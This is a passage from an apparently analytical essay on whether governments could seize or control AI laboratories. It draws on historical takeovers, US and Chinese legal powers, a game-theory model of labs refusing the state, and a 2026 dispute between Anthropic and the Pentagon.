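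Congress had authorized the takeover only for the war, and the armistice of November 1918 removed the reason for it. Burleson wanted to keep control of the telephone and telegraph systems, but the new rates had made him unpopular, and the Republicans, who opposed him, had just won both houses of Congress. The government returned the systems to the companies at the end of July 1919. After a year of government control, AT&T's rates were higher than before.

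The Navy's control of radio produced better results. Before the war, rival companies held patents on different parts of the same equipment, so nobody could build the best sets without infringing. The Navy told its suppliers to use whatever inventions they needed and promised to cover any patent claims. Manufacturers improved the vacuum tube and learned to make it in large numbers. The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, then asked Congress for a permanent naval monopoly on radio, but the bill died in committee early in 1919. The stations went back to their owners the next year. The Navy instead got an American-controlled radio industry by encouraging General Electric to buy out the British-controlled Marconi company's American business, which became the Radio Corporation of America.

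These takeovers show that even the United States will seize a strategic technology. But the government gave everything back within about three years, when elections, complaints about prices and the end of the emergency made keeping it unattractive. The effect on output is harder to judge. Telephone exchanges kept working because the same operators and engineers ran them, so k for routine service was probably close to 1. One year under Burleson is too short to show what a permanent takeover would have done to invention.

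### Inventions under secrecy orders

A state can keep an invention from others without owning it. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25 filed, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used the program to study how such orders affect research.

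Patent examiners sent anything that looked relevant to defense to a special office, where staff from four agencies reviewed it. If any agency asked for secrecy, the inventor got a letter forbidding disclosure, which was punishable by up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The inventor could not appeal. He could offer the invention to the government and seek compensation for its use, but he could not receive a patent until the order was lifted. National Cash Register stood to lose its British rights to one invention unless it pursued its application there, which the American order forbade.

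Most of the secrecy orders ended on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mainly on atomic energy. The government had imposed secrecy on many ordinary companies and then lifted it from nearly all of them at once, which made the effects of secrecy easier to study. Gross identified 8,475 of the secret patent applications in the records of three wartime agencies and combined them with data on almost 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret for longer.

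Companies that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960, and some stopped patenting altogether for a while. Large firms were less affected, and the effect was strongest among firms that had no part in the government's wartime research. When those firms' patents stayed secret for a long time, later inventors were less likely to cite them, and Gross thinks a generation of follow-on inventions never appeared. At Du Pont, the chemical company, secrecy seems to have kept inventions off the market until the orders ended.

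ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing an earlier draft of Gross's work, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. The 1945 patents were kept secret for months, and the 1940 patents for up to five years. This suggests that the longer secrecy reduced an invention's later influence, measured by citations, by about 13% (1 − 1/1.15), though inventions from the two years may have differed in other ways.

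Research probably fell less than patenting did. A company that fears a secrecy order can keep inventing without telling the Patent Office, and officials worried in 1945 that a peacetime program would lead inventors to hide their work this way. That would also hurt the government, which would no longer learn what the company had found.

The orders did achieve their purpose. Gross searched other patents and the wider literature for new technical terms from the titles of the secret patents, and found that people rarely used them until after the war. So secrecy orders can work, at least for a few years and when inventors obey. The harm was mostly in work that companies chose not to do afterwards, which an official deciding on a single application could not have seen.

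### Confiscated German chemistry

In the First World War the United States seized a large body of foreign research and let its own companies use it. German firms had received 70% of the American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910, and the American industry was well behind. A week before the armistice, Congress amended the Trading with the Enemy Act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. From 1919 to 1926 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of the confiscated chemical patents to 326 American firms at below-market rates.

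In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) asked whether licensing confiscated patents to American firms made American chemists more inventive. They divided 128,953 patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow subclasses of chemistry. American firms had taken licenses in 336 of them. If the licenses helped, American patenting should have risen faster in those 336 than in the rest, where chemists had the same tariffs and universities but no confiscated patents to use.

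Subclasses with at least one license gained 0.151 extra American patents a year, nearly 25% of the average of 0.619. Moser and Voena give 20% as their overall estimate. Each additional license added 0.072 patents a year. They also checked French inventors, who could not use the licenses, and found no effect. Firms may still have chosen to license in fields that were about to grow anyway, but tests based on the patents available for licensing, rather than the ones firms chose, gave broadly similar results.

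So a state can confiscate research and end up with more of it, but the full effect took eight to nine years. The patents did not contain everything the Germans knew. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from the confiscated patents and failed. The German firm BASF had left critical details out of its patent application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer and explosives, and American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate it. American firms seem to have learned largely by making the products themselves. At Du Pont, the company's own licenses had about four times the effect of licenses held by other firms.

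German inventors were not obviously discouraged either. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* that the American licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany, the opposite of what the hold-up problem would lead one to expect. But the German companies had lost only a set of foreign patents, and kept their laboratories, staff and rights at home. A researcher whose own government has taken the whole laboratory is in a much worse position, and may reasonably expect it to take the next one.

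The distinction between a patent and the knowledge behind it also applies to AI. A government would gain much more by seizing a finished model than by seizing a patent, but the training code is more like the German patents the Americans took. It shows what a laboratory did, but reveals much less about which alternatives failed or how the staff knew that something was going wrong.

### Engineers in prison

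In 1919 the Americans could take German patents but not German chemists. Stalin's secret police, by contrast, arrested engineers and made them work in prison design bureaus known as sharashkas. The historian Asif Siddiqi describes in *Scientists and Specialists in the Gulag* (2015) how these prisoners worked under guard on aircraft, weapons and other projects. The first sharashkas appeared around 1930, and the system grew again after the mass arrests of the late 1930s.

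Conditions in the Soviet prison design bureaus were far better than in a labor camp, so the threat of being sent back to one was a strong incentive, and successful designs sometimes led to release. Andrei Tupolev, the leading Soviet aircraft designer, worked on the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner and was released in 1941. Sergei Korolev, who had nearly died in the camps at Kolyma, worked under him in prison. Korolev later led the work that put Sputnik into orbit, but by then he had been free for more than a decade.

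The Tu-2 was a good airplane, so k was plainly not zero. A state that can stop researchers from resigning keeps at least part of what they know. But no one knows what Tupolev's bureau would have produced if the police had left it alone, and the comparison should include people who never reached a sharashka, such as the two men whom the police shot in 1938 after they had led the rocket institute where Korolev worked.

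The prisoners' guards could also check their work by seeing whether a bomber flew. It is much harder to tell whether a researcher is holding back the best idea for the next experiment, and it isn't obvious that fear would make the researcher share it. This may be a reason to expect coercion to work worse on AGI than on aircraft. But AI progress is also fairly easy to measure, and Aschenbrenner's secure site, with its restrictions on leaving, would be very mild compared with a Soviet prison.

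### Contracts instead of confiscation

During the Second World War, the American government directed a great deal of research without seizing the laboratories that did it. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, signed more than two thousand contracts with companies and universities for work on radar, medicine, explosives and other fields. The government set the goals and paid for the work, while most of the researchers stayed with their own employers. Under many of the contracts, the employer could keep the patents as long as the government could use them for free.

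In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and the economist Bhaven Sampat compared places and technologies that received more of this work with those that received less. The contracts set off local clusters of invention, with more high-technology companies and jobs, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted toward the subjects the office had paid for. So state direction can leave a research community more productive than before, even when the government chooses the problems and keeps much of the work secret.

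However, the contracts also brought a great deal of money, and Gross and Sampat could not separate the effect of government direction from that of the funding. Bush also tended to choose institutions that were already strong. A laboratory as rich as Anthropic might gain much less from a government contract than MIT did in 1940.

Gross's secrecy study allows a more useful comparison because it includes firms inside and outside the wartime research effort. Both kinds received secrecy orders, and those outside the effort reacted more strongly. Gross suggests that they suffered because they had no government customer for inventions they could not sell to anyone else. A contractor could keep working on the secret invention and get paid for it. If this is right, a government that restricts what a laboratory may release can protect k by buying the results, and restricting release while refusing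 to buy, as Washington at one point did with Anthropic, would do more damage.

### How much survives a takeover

None of these studies measures k directly, but they suggest that a single number is too simple, because a takeover can bring very little for years and a lot later.

The chemical patents suggest how much such a delay reduces the value of a seizure. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a state seizes a laboratory and gets the first year's output, then nothing for eight years while its own people learn the work, then full output forever. For the patient state in the earlier example (d = 0.9), this is worth as much as getting 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the output in every year after the first. Seizing was better than a 40% tax if k was above 33%, so this state would gain by seizing even with eight years of no output. But if private owners would have increased output by 5% a year, k had to be about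 70%, and the seizure is a clear loss.

A state in a race cannot spend eight years learning, or even one, so it depends on the existing staff. This is presumably why the workshop participants gave a consortium or a voluntary contract a combined 23% and outright nationalization 4%. One of them warned that employees might resign in protest if the government nationalized their company.

Governments have fared better when they wanted only what already existed. The telephone network ran much as before under Burleson, and a data center with finished models probably would too, as long as the technicians stayed and the models remained competitive. If the secrecy orders are representative, a government that wants only to keep a technology from others can do so for several years.

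Judging from these cases, k is probably high where a government leaves the organization intact and pays it, though that hardly counts as a seizure. It is probably low at first where a government takes the documents but loses the people. The Soviet case lies somewhere between, but k measures only output and leaves out the harm done to people. There are only a handful of cases, mostly from wartime, and none involved a field moving as fast as AI does now.

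The old cases may also mislead, because new owners of a seized AI model could need much less than eight years. A model that had been doing most of a laboratory's research might be able to reconstruct some of the missing methods for them, whereas the confiscated patents could not help an American chemist fill in what BASF had left out.

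## What can a government legally compel or take?

An American administration would need legal authority to take over an AI laboratory, and Congress has never written a law for that purpose. Officials would have to rely on older statutes, most of them written for factories, patents or atomic bombs. Under these laws, the government could much more easily stop a laboratory from sharing a model than force it to hand the model over, and it could not make researchers keep working.

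### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president order any company that can fill a defense contract to accept it and serve the government before other customers. The company gets paid, and anyone who willfully refuses risks a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) calls the law a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy under an ever-wider idea of national defense. In October 2026 the administration offered oil refineries up to $150 million under another part of the act (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it every few years.

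Under the Defense Production Act, the government could probably order a laboratory that already sells access to its models to sell some to the military, and to run military jobs first when chips are short. Model weights would be harder to obtain this way, because Commerce Department regulations allow a supplier to reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has never sold, which describes the weights of most frontier models. An order for a version without safety restrictions would also be doubtful, because retraining a model comes close to inventing a new product. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth seems to have read the act more broadly when he threatened to use it to make Anthropic hand over its technology, as Claw Times describes. The act excludes employment contracts, so the president cannot use it to make an engineer take or keep a job.

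The 1950 version also let the president requisition equipment and materials, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A similar power survives in the Selective Service Act. If a plant's operator refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces, the president may take possession of the plant and pay fair compensation. A data center might count as a plant, but a court would have to stretch the statute's "articles or materials" to cover a model.

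The Defense Production Act has been more useful for getting information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the act requiring developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large compute clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the underlying power remains. Another section of the act lets companies cooperate on defense problems with some protection from antitrust suits. Trump used it in June 2026 to speed up munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The government could use the same section to organize the consortium of laboratories that forecasters thought most likely, without seizing anything.

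### Patents and secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the wartime program that Gross studied permanent. The Patent Office must still issue a secrecy order when a defense agency finds one necessary. Each order lasts a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely. Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Inventors have somewhat better terms than in the 1940s, since they can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation for damage caused by the secrecy and for any government use.

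But the act applies only to inventions that someone has tried to patent. A laboratory that keeps its training methods as trade secrets never sends the Patent Office anything to classify, and it has no reason to file its weights there.

A different statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the government and its contractors use any patented invention without asking. The owner cannot get an injunction and can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". During the anthrax attacks of 2001, officials raised the possibility of buying generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price. The same statute covers copyrighted works, which include computer code. However, it does not require the owner to hand anything over. Cipro's patent explains how to make the drug, but a model's weights sit on private servers. The statute would matter more if the government already had a copy of the weights,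 for example on a classified network. Even then, it is unsettled whether weights can be copyrighted, and section 1498 does not cover trade secrets.

### Export controls

Export law worked much faster than any of these in 2026. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and switched the models off that day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards.

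Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a license when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

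Commerce had to interpret both grounds broadly. It had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many people thought the department lacked that power. Commerce also turned a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence into a ban on all foreigners.

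A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. Such a plaintiff has few other arguments, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

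The department lifted the controls after 18 days, far sooner than most lawsuits end. By then Anthropic had agreed to report malicious use and to work with the government on security protocols for these two models and future ones. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* says Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if the company broke its commitments. So a short ban of doubtful legality gave the government a continuing say in later releases. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 the same month because the White House had asked it to.

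The rules changed again on November 19, when the government formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The repeal removed the only published control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The government tightened control of compute instead. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small cluster by frontier standards. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the owner starts renting them to such customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI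 Chips* (2026) doubts that existing law gives the bureau this much authority, for much the same reasons as in June.

Export law lets the government block exports, but it gives the government no right to a copy of anything and provides no compensation. The power to block is effective because a company can seldom afford to find out in court whether an order was lawful.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. The act of 1954 kept this rule. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

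Courts have hardly tested this. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from unclassified sources. A judge blocked publication for months, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. According to *Born secret*, the case ended without a definitive ruling.

The government would need a new law to extend this rule to AI research in general. The statute covers atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to make energy. Officials can add substances to the list of special nuclear materials, but only ones that release large amounts of atomic energy, so they could not add a training algorithm.

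If a particular model can work out parts of a nuclear bomb design, its answers could be Restricted Data, and Princeton CITP thinks the rules may well apply to AI already. An official could then argue that the weights contain the secret, so nobody may hold them without a permit. That would be an aggressive reading of the law, but it would require no new statute. A laboratory might defeat it by removing nuclear physics from the training data.

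Under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, officials may use ordinary classification only for information that the government owns or controls or that someone produced for it. A laboratory can make its work classifiable by taking on secret projects for the government. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train special versions of commercial models in accredited data centers, where the Pentagon would own the data and company staff would need security clearances. The resulting weights would presumably be classified too, and the company that built the model might need permission to see them.

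Congress could write a born-secret rule for AI. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study, treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research but concludes that Congress would have to grant the authority.

### What the Constitution would prevent

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, usually the market price, when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court has applied this to a pesticide company's trade secrets, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), and to a farmer's raisins, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Model weights and secret algorithms would very likely count as property too. But the owner's usual remedy is to sue for money afterwards, so the clause requires the government to pay for nationalization but doesn't forbid it.

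Compensation changes the earlier comparison between taxing and seizing, which left it out. Suppose the state has to pay owners the value of all their future after-tax income, and investors are as patient as the state. Without compensation, seizure was worthwhile if (1 − d) + dk > t. The condition now becomes (1 − d) + dk > 1, which is true only if k is above 1, so the state must run the laboratory better than its owners did or lose money. Security could still justify seizure, but the patient state that expected to ruin the laboratory would have to value control at more than 81% of a year's output, up from 21%.

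Regulation is far cheaper for the state. Since *Penn Central* (1978), courts have considered how much a rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the expectations behind the investment, and what kind of government action it is. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an unsigned analysis, suggests that licensing or compute caps could count as takings if they made private AI development unviable. But owners rarely win such claims, and an 18-day ban on two products would fall far short of a taking.

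It is harder for a president to seize property without Congress. In April 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled against him, 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Truman returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks. A president who seized a laboratory on national security grounds alone would probably lose too. But the ruling would not protect the laboratory if Congress authorized the seizure, as it did with the telephones in 1918.

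The right to free speech protects some of a laboratory's work more than the rest. In the 1990s, when the United States restricted the export of encryption software, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that his source code was speech. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Research papers have a stronger claim to protection than source code does. Weights have a weaker claim because they are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn ideas, and courts let the government regulate what code does more than what it expresses. A company that keeps its methods secret gains little from a right to publish.

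### Researchers can resign

The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and American courts do not order people to carry out employment contracts. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and some of its engineers reportedly said they would quit before writing the code. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case. Drafting AI researchers would require Congress to pass a law. It could perhaps do so, since the Supreme Court upheld the military draft in 1918, but drafted researchers might still not produce good ideas.

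A government can more easily keep researchers out. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted them for Mythos 5. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban shuts out most of the engineers. They probably overestimate the share shut out, because many foreign-born engineers are now citizens. A long ban would still seriously harm development of the next model.

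### Soft nationalization

Because each of these powers gives only partial control, a government that wants more is likely to combine several. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted this in their 2024 account of soft nationalization, which listed thirteen sets of levers. Some involve management, from monitoring a laboratory to directing it. Others limit what it may develop or deploy, which customers it serves and how much compute it uses. The list also includes security measures, such as vetting staff and restricting research, and financial measures, such as shareholdings and special taxes.

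Each set runs from ordinary regulation to something close to government management. Cheng and Katzke expected Washington to move toward the stronger measures in several sets as its fears grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They thought nationalization unlikely because American politicians favor private competition, and because the laboratories are large and closely tied to the rest of their parent companies' business. In their mildest scenario, foreign states hire away top researchers. In their most severe scenario, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes terrible bioweapons easy to design. The government buys the company and bans similar private research, but does not nationalize the AI industry.

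The Cairo Review gives a more definite sequence. The government first gets visibility through reporting and testing, then requires its permission for releases, and then draws laboratories into classified work and gives itself priority on their hardware. Nationalization becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis intervenes.

In 2026, companies came to need government permission for their models while reporting, the first stage, was still nominally optional. An executive order of June 2 asked companies to voluntarily show the government their models before release, and it rejected licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department blocked two models that were already on sale. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's unpublished framework for new models as a de facto licensing system.

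One critic said Cheng and Katzke were treating AI as a normal technology. The critic argued that if the government became frightened enough of superintelligence, it would get around the legal and economic obstacles and fully nationalize AI, or do something indistinguishable from that. Cheng and Katzke answered that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government mainly wants control where national security is at stake. They also expected officials to take several years to become that alarmed, and to try milder measures in the meantime.

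The critic has a point about the law, since most of the obstacles are statutes that Congress can change. The Atomic Energy Act became law less than a year after Hiroshima. The Takings Clause would still require compensation, but a frightened government can borrow the money. It would still need willing researchers, however, and if it already had a veto and priority access, buying the shares as well would add little security. Another commenter objected that government contracts and mild oversight are too ordinary to count as nationalization of any kind. If every regulated industry counts as softly nationalized, the prediction of soft nationalization can hardly fail. The prediction is more informative if the term is kept for cases where officials decide what a laboratory may train or release.

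### China

Chinese law gives a company far fewer grounds to challenge the government in court. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 17 lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must return and pay for. Article 17 does not mention software or models, but a company asked for its weights would be unwise to rely on that omission. The constitution also allows the state to expropriate private property in the public interest, with compensation.

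China also controls technology exports. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including personalized recommendation, to its list of restricted exports, so a company needs a license before it transfers them abroad. The change came while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, and it let the Chinese government block the transfer of TikTok's recommendation algorithm to a foreign buyer.

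The state can also act from inside a company. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. The revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, expressly permits shares with extra votes or limits on transfer. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the state holds such "golden shares" in leading AI firms. They note that companies must pass a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. By the end of 2025, they say, more than 700 large models had completed the filing.

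The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to seize its laboratories because it has so many ways to steer them. It also doubts that seizure would work, because a laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. So premise 3, that the state has the power to take the work, is much closer to true in China than in America, but premise 4, that the state would gain by taking it, is no more certain there.

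### The Dutch government and Nexperia

In 2025 the Dutch government took power over a company's decisions without taking ownership. The company, Nexperia, is based in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, and makes simple chips that carmakers need in huge numbers. On September 30 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. For a year the minister could block or reverse decisions about the company's assets, staff and intellectual property.

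In a separate case that moved even faster, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang on October 1 at the request of Nexperia's European managers, and within a week it put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator.

China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda had to cut production. China started granting exemptions in November, and the minister suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

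The Dutch state easily took legal control of a company within a day, but most of the finished product was in another country, which gave that country leverage. A laboratory that trains in foreign data centers would give the host country the same kind of leverage. The court order lasted longer than the minister's, perhaps because it rested on a complaint about how Zhang ran the company and did not depend on how much political pressure the government could withstand.

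### Which assets need cooperation

A government that needed to act quickly would be most effective if it targeted the hardware, because an order to Amazon or Google to stop running a model would work even if everyone at the laboratory refused to help. The Cairo Review predicts that cloud companies will become something like regulators themselves. Amazon has already taken a step in that direction by reporting the problem with Fable to officials.

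Taking a model's weights requires a little more help, because someone has to find the files and supply the decryption keys. Very few people are needed, though, and a court can jail an employee who defies a valid order. Running the model well also takes the laboratory's own serving software and probably some of its engineers for a few weeks. The obstacle is mainly legal, because no existing American statute clearly authorizes such an order.

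Anyone who copies the weights can also copy the written part of an algorithm, but no statute in any of these countries can do much to extract the researchers' unwritten know-how. That limit will matter less if models take over more of the research.

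## Will AI companies hold together in refusing the government?

American law gives the government little power over researchers who refuse to cooperate. If every frontier laboratory refused, a government that wanted new models on its own terms would have to build them itself, but it could avoid this if even one laboratory agreed to help. Whether refusal can keep the government out therefore depends largely on whether competing companies can stick together.

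### A game with two companies

Suppose a defense ministry asks two equally good AI companies for unrestricted use of their models. If both refuse, the ministry has to buy on the companies' terms, which is worth 3 to each. If only one accepts, it gets all the ministry's business, worth 4, and the other gets nothing. If both accept, they compete for the same contracts and give up their say over how the ministry uses the models, so each gets only 1.

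| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A accepts | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B refuses, A gets 4 by accepting and 3 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing. A therefore accepts regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the ministry can create it without threatening anyone.

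Suppose the government also imposes a penalty p on any company that refuses. Accepting is then better than refusing by 1 + p. If p is above 2, two companies that both refuse get less than 1 each, so they would be better off if both accepted and have no reason to want a pact to refuse.

Staff can push a company to refuse. If a company that accepts loses q because researchers resign or stop applying, it will refuse as long as q is greater than 1 + p. That loss has to exceed the harm the government would do to the company for refusing (p) plus the small gain from the contract (1).

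Facing the same choice repeatedly can also help companies hold together. Suppose they choose every year, and each will refuse until the other accepts, and then always accept. Accepting first brings a company 4 that year and 1 a year afterward, compared with 3 a year if both keep refusing. If d measures a company's patience, as it did the state's, refusing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − d) + d, or d is at least one third. With a yearly penalty of 1 for refusing, d must be at least two thirds. Most companies are probably that patient, but a secret contract is hard for a competitor to detect, and a company that expects AGI in two years may not expect to face the choice many more times.

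A government can also punish one holdout much more easily than all its suppliers at once. Suppose a penalty of 2 falls only on a company that refuses alone, and staff anger lowers the payoff from accepting by 2. If the rival refuses, a company gets 3 by refusing and 2 by accepting. If the rival accepts, it gets −2 by refusing and −1 by accepting. Each company now wants to do whatever it thinks the other will do, so to get both to accept, the government only has to make each doubt that the other will refuse.

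The companies cannot easily settle those doubts by signing a contract with each other. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that a group of Washington lawyers had broken antitrust law by jointly refusing to defend poor clients until the city paid them more. Companies that refused over safety rather than price would have a better defense, but they would still be taking a legal risk. A pact is also less likely to hold as more companies join. If each of five companies independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is only 33%.

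### The dispute over Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they had looser terms than commercial customers. Anthropic's contract let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military did with the model and had no technical way to enforce the two bans, so it relied on the military to honor the contract.

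In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept these restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

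When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

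Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses.

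Anthropic received the formal designations, under two procurement laws, on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said "we are very close here". They never reached a deal. On March 5, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, which was far narrower than Hegseth's announcement.

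### What the competitors did

Anthropic's rivals had a lot to gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Claude was then the only AI system operating in the Pentagon's classified cloud. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic, although Altman had just said he shared Anthropic's two limits.

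OpenAI's acceptance was less clear-cut than the betrayal in the two-company game. Its contract allowed all lawful purposes, but the company said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his employees that these protections were "safety theater". After complaints from users and staff, Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. So some pressure from employees and the public also affected the company that accepted, but it changed the contract rather than ending it.

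Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had tried to prevent this outcome with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's fear that the others would give in, and wanted the companies to stand together. In game terms, they were trying to convince each company that its rival would refuse, but they could not commit their employers to anything.

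Other companies were more willing to help Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in their personal capacities and another from four technology trade associations. A company gives up far less by supporting a competitor's lawsuit than by turning down a contract, and government suppliers also had a selfish reason to support this one. Trade groups told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

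### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, DC, on March 9 because challenges under the two procurement laws go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on March 26, but the department did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). In Washington, the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

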